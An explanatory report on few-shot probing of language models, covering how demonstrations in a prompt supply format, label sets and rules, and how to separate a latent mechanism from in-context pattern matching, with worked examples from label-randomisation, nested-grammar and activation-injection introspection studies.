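# Few-shot probing of language models: telling a latent mechanism from in-context pattern matching

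## What is few-shot probing, and why do researchers use it?

Few-shot probing tests what a language model can do. A researcher writes a handful of worked examples, adds a new question of the same kind, and looks at how the model continues the text. The method takes little effort and works on any model that accepts text. For some models, it is almost the only way to get an answer that can be scored. Its weakness is that the examples usually show the behaviour being tested as well as how to answer, so a correct answer may come from an ability the model already had or from the pattern in the examples.

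Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It generates longer passages by adding one token and repeating the computation. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine this computation, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. Most developers then post-train the model, adjusting its weights further so that it follows instructions and replies as an assistant. The text given to the model is called the prompt, and an example in the prompt that shows both an input and its answer is called a demonstration.

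A few-shot test includes several demonstrations, while a zero-shot test has none, only an instruction or a bare question. The use of these terms for language models goes back mainly to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion weights, on more than two dozen datasets. They tested it with an instruction alone, with one demonstration, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% in these three conditions, with the same weights throughout. Brown and colleagues called the process in-context learning, and meant the term to be neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

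Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) give a sample prompt in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*: "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". Both example sums are one too high, so a model that follows the examples answers 12 instead of the correct 11.

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan say they think studying models through prompting doesn't deserve its reputation for trickery. They compare it to studying the behaviour of an unfamiliar organism, and point out that researchers discovered few-shot learning itself through prompting.

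### Why a base model can fail a test it could pass

Brown and colleagues acknowledged that zero-shot tests are in some cases "unfairly hard". They gave the example of a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, who would be unsure what to put in it. Base models have a further problem because they are not trained specifically to answer questions. On a web page, a question may be followed by an answer or by more questions.

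Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, looked at what GPT-3 models wrote when they scored badly on zero-shot translation from French to English. Often the models had not attempted a translation, and instead continued with another French sentence or a row of blanks, as if for a student to fill in. A model can also give the right answer in a form that the scoring misses, such as a paragraph when the scoring checks for one word.

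Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, likens zero-shot testing to shouting a question at a passer-by, and offers a deliberately loose formula for the probability of a response R:

log P(R) ≈ Σ L(R | c) · L(c | prompt) + bias(R) + noise

The sum runs over the contexts c that the text might belong to, such as an exam, a joke or a careless forum post. The first factor is how likely R is in that context, and the second is how likely the context is, given the prompt. The bias term is a tendency towards R regardless of the question. In this model, a demonstration can help just by making an exam a more likely context than a joke.

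Lampinen had a concrete case in mind. Earlier work had found people better than models at choosing a singular or plural verb in sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. The people had done 40 training trials and received feedback; the models had received nothing. Without a prompt, Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion weights, did worse than chance in two of the hard conditions. After two correct sentences of a simpler structure it made fewer errors than the people in every condition. (The people worked in Italian and the model in English, so the comparison is not exact.)

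Cognitive scientists describe the gap using Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the knowledge or capacity inside a system, and performance, what the system does when someone tests it. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines, and gives two examples from psychology. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. A chimpanzee's vocal tract cannot produce spoken English, so researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim sign language, but he still did not acquire its syntax. Removing an obstacle to performance can therefore reveal a capacity or strengthen the case that it is missing.

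A few-shot control applies this reasoning to language models. Researchers add a test condition with a handful of demonstrations to rule out the possibility that a model failed only because it did not know how to answer. The parallel with the infants is imperfect. Measuring where an infant looks removes the need for skilled hands without giving any hint about gravity, but the same text that shows a model how to answer also shows it solved cases. Lampinen also relays an older complaint that claims about competence are very hard to refute, since after any failure some untried condition might still have brought success.

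### Locating a task or teaching it

Reynolds and McDonell argued that GPT-3 often learns nothing from demonstrations. In their view, the examples locate a task the model had already learned in training, and a better instruction would work as well. They tested this on translation using BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations. When they reran OpenAI's prompts, the larger of two models scored 18.7 with no demonstrations and 27.9 with ten. When they cut the prompt down to the labels "French:" and "English:", the same model scored 33.3 with no demonstrations and 33.4 with ten. A single demonstration lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated its content as the start of a story.

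The result is not entirely uniform. On the smaller model, bare labels without demonstrations scored 23.5, slightly below the 25.1 of the OpenAI-style prompt with ten demonstrations. Brown and colleagues had also reported 38.3 for the larger model with 64 demonstrations, a condition that Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun.

Translation is also the task that best supports Reynolds and McDonell's view. Ten sentence pairs are too few to teach a model French, so it must have learned French in training. Brown and colleagues agreed about translation, but thought a model was more likely to learn some other tasks from scratch in the prompt, such as unscrambling words or defining nonsense words. They described a spectrum between learning a task from the prompt and recognizing one learned in training, and left open where GPT-3 falls on it, which may vary by task. That still seems the right starting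 point. Reynolds and McDonell established that a rise in score from zero-shot to few-shot is not, by itself, evidence that the model learned the task from the prompt.

### A yes-or-no test

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which carry the intermediate results of the computation. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations, though the model may not use it. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compares internal measurements of this general kind with behaviour, and reports that instruction training improved performance on language tasks but hardly changed the underlying competence.

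Researchers can also alter a model's activations at some layer by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers meant to push the computation towards a concept. For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computes a vector v for "bread" by taking the activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average over 100 unrelated words. While the model is answering something else, the activations h at that layer are replaced with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

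Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used such vectors to test whether models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey told the model that an experimenter might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1, a post-trained model from Anthropic, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of injection trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

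In the yes-or-no half of that test, the hit rate is the share of injection trials answered yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of control trials answered yes. Discrimination is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the post-trained version of Google's Gemma 3 27B had an average hit rate of 38.2% and no false alarms. The base version had nearly the same hit rate, around 40%, but it also answered yes in 42.3% of the control trials, so it showed no discrimination. Lindsey likewise found no base model with a net score above zero.

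Perhaps base models cannot do this, or perhaps the base version of Gemma, which got the test as a plain-text dialogue, was only writing a plausible continuation. A researcher who suspects the latter could add a few-shot control. The prompt would contain six complete trials, three with an injection and the answer "yes" and three without one and the answer "no", followed by a seventh with its answer left blank. If the model then answers the seventh trial correctly in most prompts, at least three explanations would fit.

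The model may have a latent mechanism, which is a computation for the target behaviour that training has already built into the weights, so the model doesn't have to learn the rule from the demonstrations. The target behaviour is the one whose source is in question, in this case reporting an injection. If the base model has such a mechanism, it could already tell disturbed activations from undisturbed ones and report the difference, and the six trials only showed it that this dialogue calls for a true one-word answer.

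Or the model may succeed through in-context rule learning, in which it infers a rule from the demonstrations and applies it, without having had a mechanism for that rule beforehand. The model can still use activations from the earlier trials when it processes the seventh. If the three yes trials share some feature, perhaps only unusually large activations at one layer, the model can answer yes when the seventh trial has that feature too. Its answer depends on the injection, so it does discriminate between trials, but before the six demonstrations nothing in the model linked large activations at that layer to the word "yes".

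Surface copying requires even less, because the model only continues a pattern in the demonstrated answers, such as their frequency or order, without using the test input. If the six answers alternate, starting with yes, the model will answer yes on the seventh trial with or without an injected vector. If every prompt used this order and the experimenter always injected a concept in the seventh trial, the model would get a perfect score by copying. The model may also repeat whichever answer is more common; *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions a bias towards frequent words as a known weakness of few-shot prompts. This report uses "pattern matching" for both surface copying and in-context rule learning when the difference does not matter.

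Demonstrations might also change the model's tendency to answer yes, which is the bias term in Lampinen's formula. If the model has no internal signal of the injection, a stronger tendency to answer yes raises hits and false alarms together, so discrimination stays at zero. The same shift can raise hits a lot while barely raising false alarms in a model that has a signal but also a strong tendency to answer no.

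*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a roughly similar pattern for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. By default, the model's answers denied any injection, but readings from its inner layers showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last few layers. Adding a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6%. If the model had no signal of the injection, a greater readiness to report one could not have raised detection so much more than false alarms.

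The injection itself could also bias a model towards answering yes. Lindsey checked this on Opus 4.1 by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. Researchers would need to repeat this check for a base model with six demonstrations in its prompt.

### In what sense an ability can be "already there"

In a weak sense, every few-shot success brings out something the model already had, because demonstrations don't change its weights. Write the model as a function f with weights θ. Its zero-shot answer to a question q is f(q; θ), and its answer after demonstrations D is f(D, q; θ). Since θ is the same in both, the weights already determined how the model would answer after D. If "latent" is used in this sense, it applies to every few-shot success and doesn't distinguish between them.

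The plus-one sums show why that sense is too weak to be useful. After two sums that are one too high, the model adds an extra one to the third. With other demonstrations, it might have added two. The model's ability to add came from training, but the extra one came from the prompt, so it would be odd to say that training had given it a mechanism for a + b + 1 in particular.

From here on, this report therefore uses "latent mechanism" in the stronger sense, to mean a computation for the target behaviour that is in the weights and whose rule does not come from the demonstrations. Such a mechanism may still be inactive until a suitable prompt activates it. But prompts that carry no information about the rule should be able to activate it, such as a clear instruction or demonstrations of an unrelated task with the same yes-or-no answers.

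Some cases are borderline because whether a mechanism counts as latent depends on how one describes the target behaviour. Suppose the base model's activations register an injection, but nothing connects that signal to the model's output until six demonstrations supply the connection. The ability to detect the injection was then latent, but the model learned the rule for reporting it in context. Two researchers could disagree about whether the same successful run shows an existing ability if one means detecting the injection and the other means reporting it.

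## Why can the same examples not settle both questions?

A researcher who adds a few-shot control usually wants to know whether the model failed only because the prompt did not show how to answer, and whether the model has a latent mechanism. The examples bear on both questions, so a higher score alone cannot settle either.

Separating them takes four kinds of prompt. For the injection test of the last section, they might look like this:

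| | Behaviour not shown | Behaviour shown |
|---|---|---|
| Format not shown | Zero-shot: the bare question | Behaviour only: a loose prose account of earlier trials and what the model reported |
| Format shown | Format-only control: unrelated yes-or-no questions with their answers | Few-shot: complete trials with their answers |

A comparison of zero-shot with few-shot uses two opposite corners of this table. Let Z be the score in the zero-shot cell, F in the format-only cell, B in the behaviour-only cell and X in the few-shot cell. The gain then has three parts:

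X − Z = (F − Z) + (B − Z) + (X − F − B + Z)

The first part is the effect of showing the format, and the second is the effect of showing the behaviour. The third is their interaction, which is any effect of showing both beyond the sum of their separate effects. The interaction can be large. A model that can pick up a rule from demonstrations may still score badly if it gives the wrong kind of answer, so showing the behaviour may do little unless the prompt also shows the format. A researcher who has only Z and X can calculate the total of the three parts but not the size of each.

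### The missing cell, with numbers

In a hypothetical example, a researcher runs the injection test on a base model, with 100 trials in which a concept is present and 100 in which it is absent. Zero-shot, the model answers yes in 10 of the present trials and 5 of the absent ones, and most of its other answers are unusable. Discrimination, the difference between the two yes rates, is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. With six demonstrations, the model answers yes in 70 of the present trials and 30 of the absent ones, so discrimination rises to 0.40. This increase does not establish that the model could detect injections all along and only needed to see how to answer.

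The researcher then runs the format-only control and gets 65 hits and 28 false alarms. Discrimination is 0.37, so the format alone accounts for 0.32 of the total gain of 0.35. Showing the behaviour as well adds 0.03, well within the standard error of about 0.09 for that difference. The model therefore appears to have been able to tell the trials apart before any demonstration gave it a rule for doing so.

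But suppose the format-only control had given 25 hits and 25 false alarms. The model now answers in a usable form but says yes equally often with and without an injection, so discrimination is zero. The whole 0.40 appears only when the prompt shows the behaviour. The tempting report now looks wrong, although the zero-shot and few-shot scores have not changed. Even this result would not prove that the demonstrations taught the model the rule, since a latent mechanism might need a better cue than unrelated yes-or-no questions. Writing a good format-only prompt is difficult and has its own section.

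Scoring only the usable zero-shot answers could bias the estimate of discrimination, because the model might answer usably on just those trials where the injection disturbed it least, or most. Suppose the model gave 20 usable answers in the present trials, 10 of them yes, and 20 in the absent trials, 5 of them yes. Discrimination among those answers is 0.25. If we allow for every way the 160 unusable trials could have gone, true discrimination could be anywhere from −0.75 to 0.85.

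The behaviour-only cell matters less in practice. It is hard to fill, because almost any description of the behaviour reveals something about the format, and it is mainly useful for measuring the interaction. The difference between few-shot and format-only, X − F, already holds the format fixed, but it may not generalise from one model to another. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) suggests that smaller models may mainly learn the output format and the set of possible answers from demonstrations, while larger ones also learn ways of reasoning.

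### How much a success should change one's mind

The confound can also be put in terms of evidence. Consider two hypotheses: the model has a latent mechanism, or it has none and can succeed only through pattern matching. A researcher thinks they are equally likely, and expects a few-shot success with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.8 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a success are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of those probabilities:

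(0.5 / 0.5) × (0.9 / 0.8) = 1.125

Odds of 1.125 to 1 are a probability of 0.53. The researcher started at 0.50, so the success barely changed the probability. Both hypotheses predicted it.

A diagnostic question is a test question on which the competing explanations predict different answers. Suppose a model with a latent mechanism answers it correctly with probability 0.8, and a model that relies on pattern matching does so with probability 0.1. If the two explanations start out equally likely, a right answer raises the probability that the model has the mechanism to 0.89, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.18. The diagnostic question is harder than the ordinary test even for a model with the mechanism, but it is far better evidence of whether the model has one.

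Repeating the ordinary test makes the score more precise but leaves its source as uncertain as before. Eighteen successes with a ratio of 1.125 each would provide about as much evidence as one right answer to the diagnostic question only if each success were independent evidence. But if six demonstrations taught this model the rule once, they very probably will again, so a second success is close to certain under both hypotheses.

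This depends mostly on the 0.8, the chance that a model without the mechanism could get the rule from the demonstrations. For translation from French, that chance should be close to zero. If it were 0.01, a single success would raise the probability of a latent mechanism to 0.99. For the sums in the last section that come out one too high, it should be close to one. Between these extremes, people can reasonably disagree about what the same few-shot success shows.

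### What a failure shows

With the same numbers, a few-shot failure has probability 0.1 if the model has a latent mechanism and 0.2 if it does not. A failure therefore lowers the probability of a mechanism from 0.50 to 0.33, a much bigger change than a success produces. The model could have reached the right answer through a latent mechanism or by matching the pattern in the examples, and it did neither. The failure also makes it harder to argue that the model just did not know how to answer. A few-shot control is therefore most useful to a researcher who suspects that the ability is missing.

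Still, 0.33 is well above zero. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but seldom its failures. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a capable model fail, and demonstrations don't reliably remove any of them.

A test may require more than the ability it is meant to measure. A researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or can check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second test because they don't have to answer a question about grammar. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding tests lowered scores most in models with fewer weights or less training.

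A model may also have too little computation before it must answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal step as often as the researcher allows. The model had to fill a blank in a sentence about someone who bought larger jars because the ____ were too big. With few repetitions it preferred "jars", and with more it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". Few-shot prompts can create this obstacle themselves, because if every demonstration has a one-word answer, the model will probably answer in one word too, without writing out intermediate steps.

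The last obstacle is that mechanisms can interfere with each other. Small networks trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock face, can develop a general method and still fail on new sums. The answers they memorised earlier interfere with the method until further training removes those answers.

Demonstrations can also interfere by suggesting a simpler rule than the one the researcher intended. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, told models that a wug is a beaver and a dax is a gorilla, and tested whether they would conclude that the wug has a flat tail. The models could work out which animal has the property or go by position, because the correct animal came in the same position in every demonstration within a prompt. When the models only had to complete a statement,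 six demonstrations brought most of them from chance to roughly their level of knowledge about real animals. When they had to answer the question "Which one of them has a flat tail?", several base models went by position, and some did worse than chance on test items where position pointed to the wrong animal. A researcher who used only those items would have seen a clear few-shot failure that was partly caused by the demonstrations.

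### The dispute over nested grammar

A verb in English agrees with its own subject, whatever nouns come between them. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", the verb "holds" belongs to "man" and "are" belongs to "keys". In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models could match each verb to its subject in such sentences. They used four sizes of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, two versions of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, and two Italian models. They compared the probability each model gave the correct verb form with the probability it gave the wrong one, without asking the model a question.

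Without the words "near the cabinet", the English GPT-2 models made almost no errors on the inner verb. With such a phrase added, they fell below chance in one condition, where the first and third nouns were plural and the inner subject was singular. In sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", they usually preferred "hold" to "holds". They stayed above chance on the outer verb, although it is further from its subject. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers, the type of network these models use, are more brittle than people in handling syntax.

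The human results came from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, with 61 Italian-speaking psychology students. The students read sentences one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed an error. They did only just better than chance on the inner verb of the longer sentences (p = 0.028). Each of their two sessions began with the 40 training trials, which used different vocabulary but included every type of sentence in the experiment. The feedback continued through the test.

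Lampinen objected that the models had received no such preparation. After being given two simpler sentences, the larger Chinchilla model did better than the students. Lappin (2026) recounts in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that a smaller version with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people after the same two sentences, and that eight sentences improved both models further. Lampinen also tried sentences with deeper nesting than the students had faced, and the models still matched or beat the human scores. A reanalysis of the students' answers suggested that the students might not have been above chance on the hardest sentences at the start of the experiment.

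This is a convincing case that the original comparison was unfair. Millière and Rathkopf treat it that way, and Lappin accepts the result too, while arguing that models process such sentences differently from people because they can retain far more of the preceding text. But a fair comparison can still leave open where the ability came from. Someone can object that the two sentences taught Chinchilla the task, and Lampinen could reply that the training trials may have taught the students too, especially if they began at chance. The people and the model would then have had equal treatment, but the experiment would show how well each does after some teaching rather than what each could do beforehand.

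The objection has some merit. Since the scoring used only probabilities, the models could not have failed by answering in the wrong form. The two sentences instead made it more likely that the text was careful prose full of nested clauses, and they showed correct agreement inside such clauses. In the table's terms, the kind of text is the format and the agreement is the behaviour. A format-only prompt for this task would therefore contain careful sentences without nested clauses.

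From two short examples like "The keys that the man holds are", a model might learn only that the first verb agrees with the second noun and the second verb with the first. This rule also gives the right answers when "near the cabinet" is added, so success on those longer sentences doesn't rule it out. The rule fails with deeper nesting. In "The keys that the man that the dogs see holds are", the first verb agrees with the third noun, and the rule would wrongly produce "sees". Lampinen's test on deeper sentences is therefore the most informative part of the study for this question. A model that gets them right must be using something more general, which it is unlikely to have learned from two simple sentences. The result favours a latent mechanism that the prompt brought out, but a general rule of matching verbs to nouns in reverse order would also give the right answers, and behaviour alone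 can't show where the model got that rule.

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "learning". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, suggest that it can be called a kind of in-context learning whenever earlier text helps a model predict later text. Subject-verb agreement would then count, because the subject helps the model predict the verb. But the subject only indicates whether the verb should be singular or plural, and the dispute is about where the model got the rule that links subject and verb.

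Later work on similar sentences had the same problem. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) cites a finding that language models, like people, judge sentences with clauses nested in the middle to be ungrammatical. Hardt, in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, reports that GPT-4 remains highly accurate on them with five examples in the prompt. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, point out that Hardt did not check whether GPT-4 was following the structure of the sentences or guessing from their meaning, as a reader can guess who chased whom from the words "dog", "cat" and "chased" alone.

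To separate the two, they wrote pairs of sentences with the same structure, one plausible and one absurd, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", and asked questions about who did what. They tested three models from 2025 without extended reasoning. Accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. The models did about equally well on both kinds of sentence with one or two nested clauses, but better on the plausible ones with three or more. At the deepest level, the average gap was more than nine percentage points. Versions of the models that reason at length before answering were more accurate. Answering these questions takes more than choosing a verb form, so the results don't contradict Lampinen's, but they do show that a model can answer questions about nested sentences correctly while relying little on grammar.

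Madhusudan and colleagues also ran a small comparison with 24 volunteers. Each volunteer saw only one sentence, compared with the 540 that the Italian students had read, so that nobody could get used to the construction.

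## What do examples in a prompt contribute to the answers?

To study what demonstrations contribute, researchers since 2022 have mostly changed one thing about them, such as making the answers wrong, and measured how far the score falls.

### Correct labels and random ones

In a classification task, a demonstration pairs an input, such as a film review, with a label, such as "positive". In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) kept the inputs but replaced each label with one drawn at random from the allowed labels. They tested six models, from 774 million weights to the size of GPT-3, on as many as 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. A conventional classifier learns nothing useful from random labels, but nearly all of these models lost only 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and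 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

Other changes to the examples did more harm. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict a label from an input, but by almost nothing when the model scored the input given each label. Examples that contained only inputs or only labels helped little or not at all. Apparently the models learned from the prompt what sort of text to expect, which labels to choose from and how the two alternate, but had already learned in training which label suits which input.

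Min and colleagues took this as support for Reynolds and McDonell's view that demonstrations locate a task the model already knows, though they still thought demonstrations were the clearest way to specify a task. The result is more striking because they compared only the probabilities of the allowed labels, so no model could fail by writing a paragraph or another review instead of a label. The measured gain from demonstrations therefore excludes their simplest benefit, which is getting a usable answer.

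But there are some large exceptions to the averages. On phrases from financial news, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 14 points. Yoo and colleagues replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) that reversed labels substantially lower classification scores. Some of the disagreement comes from how the labels were changed. In a two-way task, random labels are right about half the time, so they support no rule, whereas reversed labels consistently support the opposite rule. That can't be the whole explanation, because Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. These preserved at least 92% of the gain in three of four combinations of model and task type, but lowered the score by nearly 10 points in the fourth. The choice of models and datasets probably matters too.

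### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two things a model might be doing. In task recognition, it works out from the inputs and the labels which familiar task it faces, then relies on its training. In task learning, it picks up from the demonstrations which label goes with which input. If a model relies purely on recognition, the pairing makes no difference to its answer y on a test input x:

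p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ})

They measured recognition by using random labels. To measure learning, they kept each input matched to its correct label but replaced the label names with numbers, letters or symbols, and removed all description of the task from the prompt. They also changed which replacement stood for which label from prompt to prompt, because the model associated even "0" with "negative".

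They ran both tests on 16 classification datasets with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. Scores with random labels hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above chance. With meaningless labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, but large ones improved steadily. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with meaningless labels as with correct labels in plain English. The gap between scores with correct and random labels was also wider in larger models. Min and colleagues had run most of their experiments on models with 13 billion weights or fewer, where that gap is small.

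In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues ran a similar test with labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", using 16 demonstrations per class by default. According to Pan and colleagues, the results agreed with their own, and instruction training strengthened a model's reliance on the usual meanings of labels more than its ability to learn new ones. Model size also matters for the last section's Bayesian calculation, because larger models seem more likely to learn a rule from the demonstrations without a latent mechanism. Evidence that small models learn very little from demonstrations may not apply to large ones.

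Task learning in this sense differs somewhat from in-context rule learning. Suppose the demonstrations label hostile reviews 0 and friendly ones 1. The model has to learn from the prompt which number means which, but it may use a mechanism it already had to tell hostile reviews from friendly ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might map the symbols back to familiar concepts, which they say could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Replacing "yes" and "no" with "A" and "B" in the injection test would therefore not settle whether the ability to detect injections was latent.

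A model's reliance on recognition or learning can also change while it trains. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, repeated both tests on copies of models saved at 17 points in training. From one copy to the next, one score often rose while the other fell, in some models more than half the time. Two copies of the same model could therefore have similar few-shot scores for different reasons.

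### Label set, format and corrections

All of these experiments compare scores across whole datasets. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead followed individual questions from the zero-shot to the few-shot condition and sorted the answers into three groups. Some answers were outside the label set, like "neutral" when the only choices are positive and negative. Others were in the label set but in a form that the scoring program misses, like "none-entailment" for "not entailment". The rest were usable.

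Long and colleagues then divided the gain in accuracy into three parts. The label-set part is the number of correct answers gained as answers move into the label set, minus any lost as answers move out of it, divided by the number of questions. The format part is the same calculation for answers that were in the label set but in the wrong form. The last part counts only questions with a usable answer in both conditions. It is the number that went from wrong to right, minus the number that went from right to wrong, divided by the total number of questions. They call this part "discrimination", but "net corrections" is a safer name here because the calculation doesn't involve hits and false alarms.

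Suppose a model answers 100 two-way questions. Without demonstrations, 30 answers are outside the label set, 20 are in the wrong format, and 50 are usable, of which 40 are correct. With demonstrations, all 100 are usable. The model gets 24 of the 30 label-set failures right and 15 of the 20 format failures. Among the other 50 questions, five wrong answers become correct and four correct answers become wrong. Accuracy rises from 40% to 80%. Of those 40 points, 24 come from the label set, 15 from the format, and one from net corrections.

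Long and colleagues tested four post-trained models on nine classification datasets with five demonstrations. The label-set and format parts of the gain were positive for every model and dataset, and made up a large share of it. Demonstrations corrected many wrong answers but made a comparable number of right answers wrong, so net corrections were small and unstable, and on every dataset they were negative for at least one model. An instruction that listed the allowed labels worked about as well as the demonstrations for three of the four models, and adding demonstrations to it helped little.

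The label-set and format parts do not necessarily measure knowledge the model already had. In the example, a model that only guessed on the 50 newly usable questions would get about 25 right, and the method would credit 25 points to label set and format. A model that scores high on those questions is doing more than guessing, but it could have learned the rule from the demonstrations at the same time as the labels.

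Long and colleagues also put wrong labels in the demonstrations. Just as many answers became usable as before, but net corrections fell sharply. They suggest this explains why Min and colleagues saw so little harm from wrong labels. It can be only part of the explanation, because Min and colleagues' scoring ruled out unusable answers.

Net corrections rose when Long and colleagues chose demonstrations that closely resembled the test question. The models tended to repeat the labels of these demonstrations, which were usually also correct for the test question. When the similar demonstrations all came from the wrong classes, the models scored worse than with randomly chosen ones. A few-shot control can have the same flaw. If the concept injected in the seventh trial also appears in one of the six demonstrations, the model may repeat that demonstration's answer because the trials look alike.

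### Rules that are not in the training data

Sentiment and topic labels are common on the web, so models can be expected to recognise them. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on nine tasks where they could rely much less on such familiarity. The tasks included deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has an even number of zeros, whether a list of moves connects two parts of a path through a maze, and whether a vending machine's final balance is correct. The tests used up to 100 demonstrations and collected 1.89 million predictions per model.

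In seven of the nine tasks, average accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 demonstrations. Min and colleagues had found little improvement beyond eight demonstrations on familiar tasks. De Wynter also replaced the words of the instructions with random ones. Accuracy started low, but with enough demonstrations it roughly matched the accuracy achieved with sensible instructions. The demonstrations evidently gave the models some information about these tasks.

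Even here, part of the gain came from format. Without an instruction, average accuracy on the maze-path task rose from 9% with two demonstrations to 77% with 100. The test sets had equal numbers of yes and no answers, so a model that guessed in the right form would score about 50%. De Wynter counted unusable answers as wrong, and most of the answers given with two demonstrations must have been unusable. About 41 points of the 68-point rise could come from learning to guess in the right form. The other 27 points require the model to make some use of the test input.

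The models' accuracy fell when the test items came from a different distribution than the demonstrations, most of all when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31 points. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning but relies too much on statistical regularities in the prompt. The study left out models trained to reason at length, so it may understate what current models can learn from demonstrations.

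### When the labels override the input

Random labels do little harm partly because they are varied. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models, with 0.8 to 8 billion weights, on short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks", which the models had to label "dog" or "cat". With eight demonstrations with balanced labels, the models classified 51% to 86% of the dog descriptions correctly. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", no model got more than 12% right, and four of the six got none. The same happened with positive and negative reviews, hot and cold things, and big and small ones.

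Majority-label bias is a tendency to give whichever answer is most common in the demonstrations. On the dog-and-cat task, accuracy fell as the share of "cat" labels grew. The largest model still got 42% right with seven "cat" labels out of eight, but 0% with all eight, which is an extreme form of the bias. Liu also found a strong recency bias, a tendency to follow the latest demonstrations. A single correct "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% in the last position but had no effect in the first. A common remedy is to measure how likely a model is to give each label when the input has no content, and adjust its answers accordingly. On this task, that still left a gap of 40 points.

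The models that Liu tested without demonstrations classified 90% to 100% of the descriptions correctly, so the uniform labels hid their ability to do the task. A few-shot control can therefore cause the kind of false failure that researchers add it to prevent. Balancing the answers in the examples removes the majority answer, and varying their order keeps a final "yes" from biasing every prompt the same way.

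Liu's next test used labels drawn from five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models assigned these words 42% to 67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that this contradicts the theory that models treat demonstrations as evidence about which known task they face, since no known task has such answers. That seems too strong, because after eight nonsense answers in a row, a ninth is a sensible prediction under almost any theory. In practice, though, a model may never give the correct answer if that word is missing from the demonstrations.

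Liu also separated the form of the answers from their content. When the demonstrations used "very positive" and "very negative" in equal numbers, the models nearly always began with "very" and could still choose the right word after it. When every demonstration said "very negative", the models still answered in that form but got most positive reviews wrong.

These results conflict with one of de Wynter's, in which GPT-4o did at least as well as usual when every demonstration had a negative label. GPT-4o is a much larger post-trained model, and most of de Wynter's prompts included instructions. Liu found that a chat format reduced one post-trained model's drop to 18 points, though another model behaved unpredictably. Liu's experiments are the closer comparison for a few-shot control on a base model.

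### Sound and images

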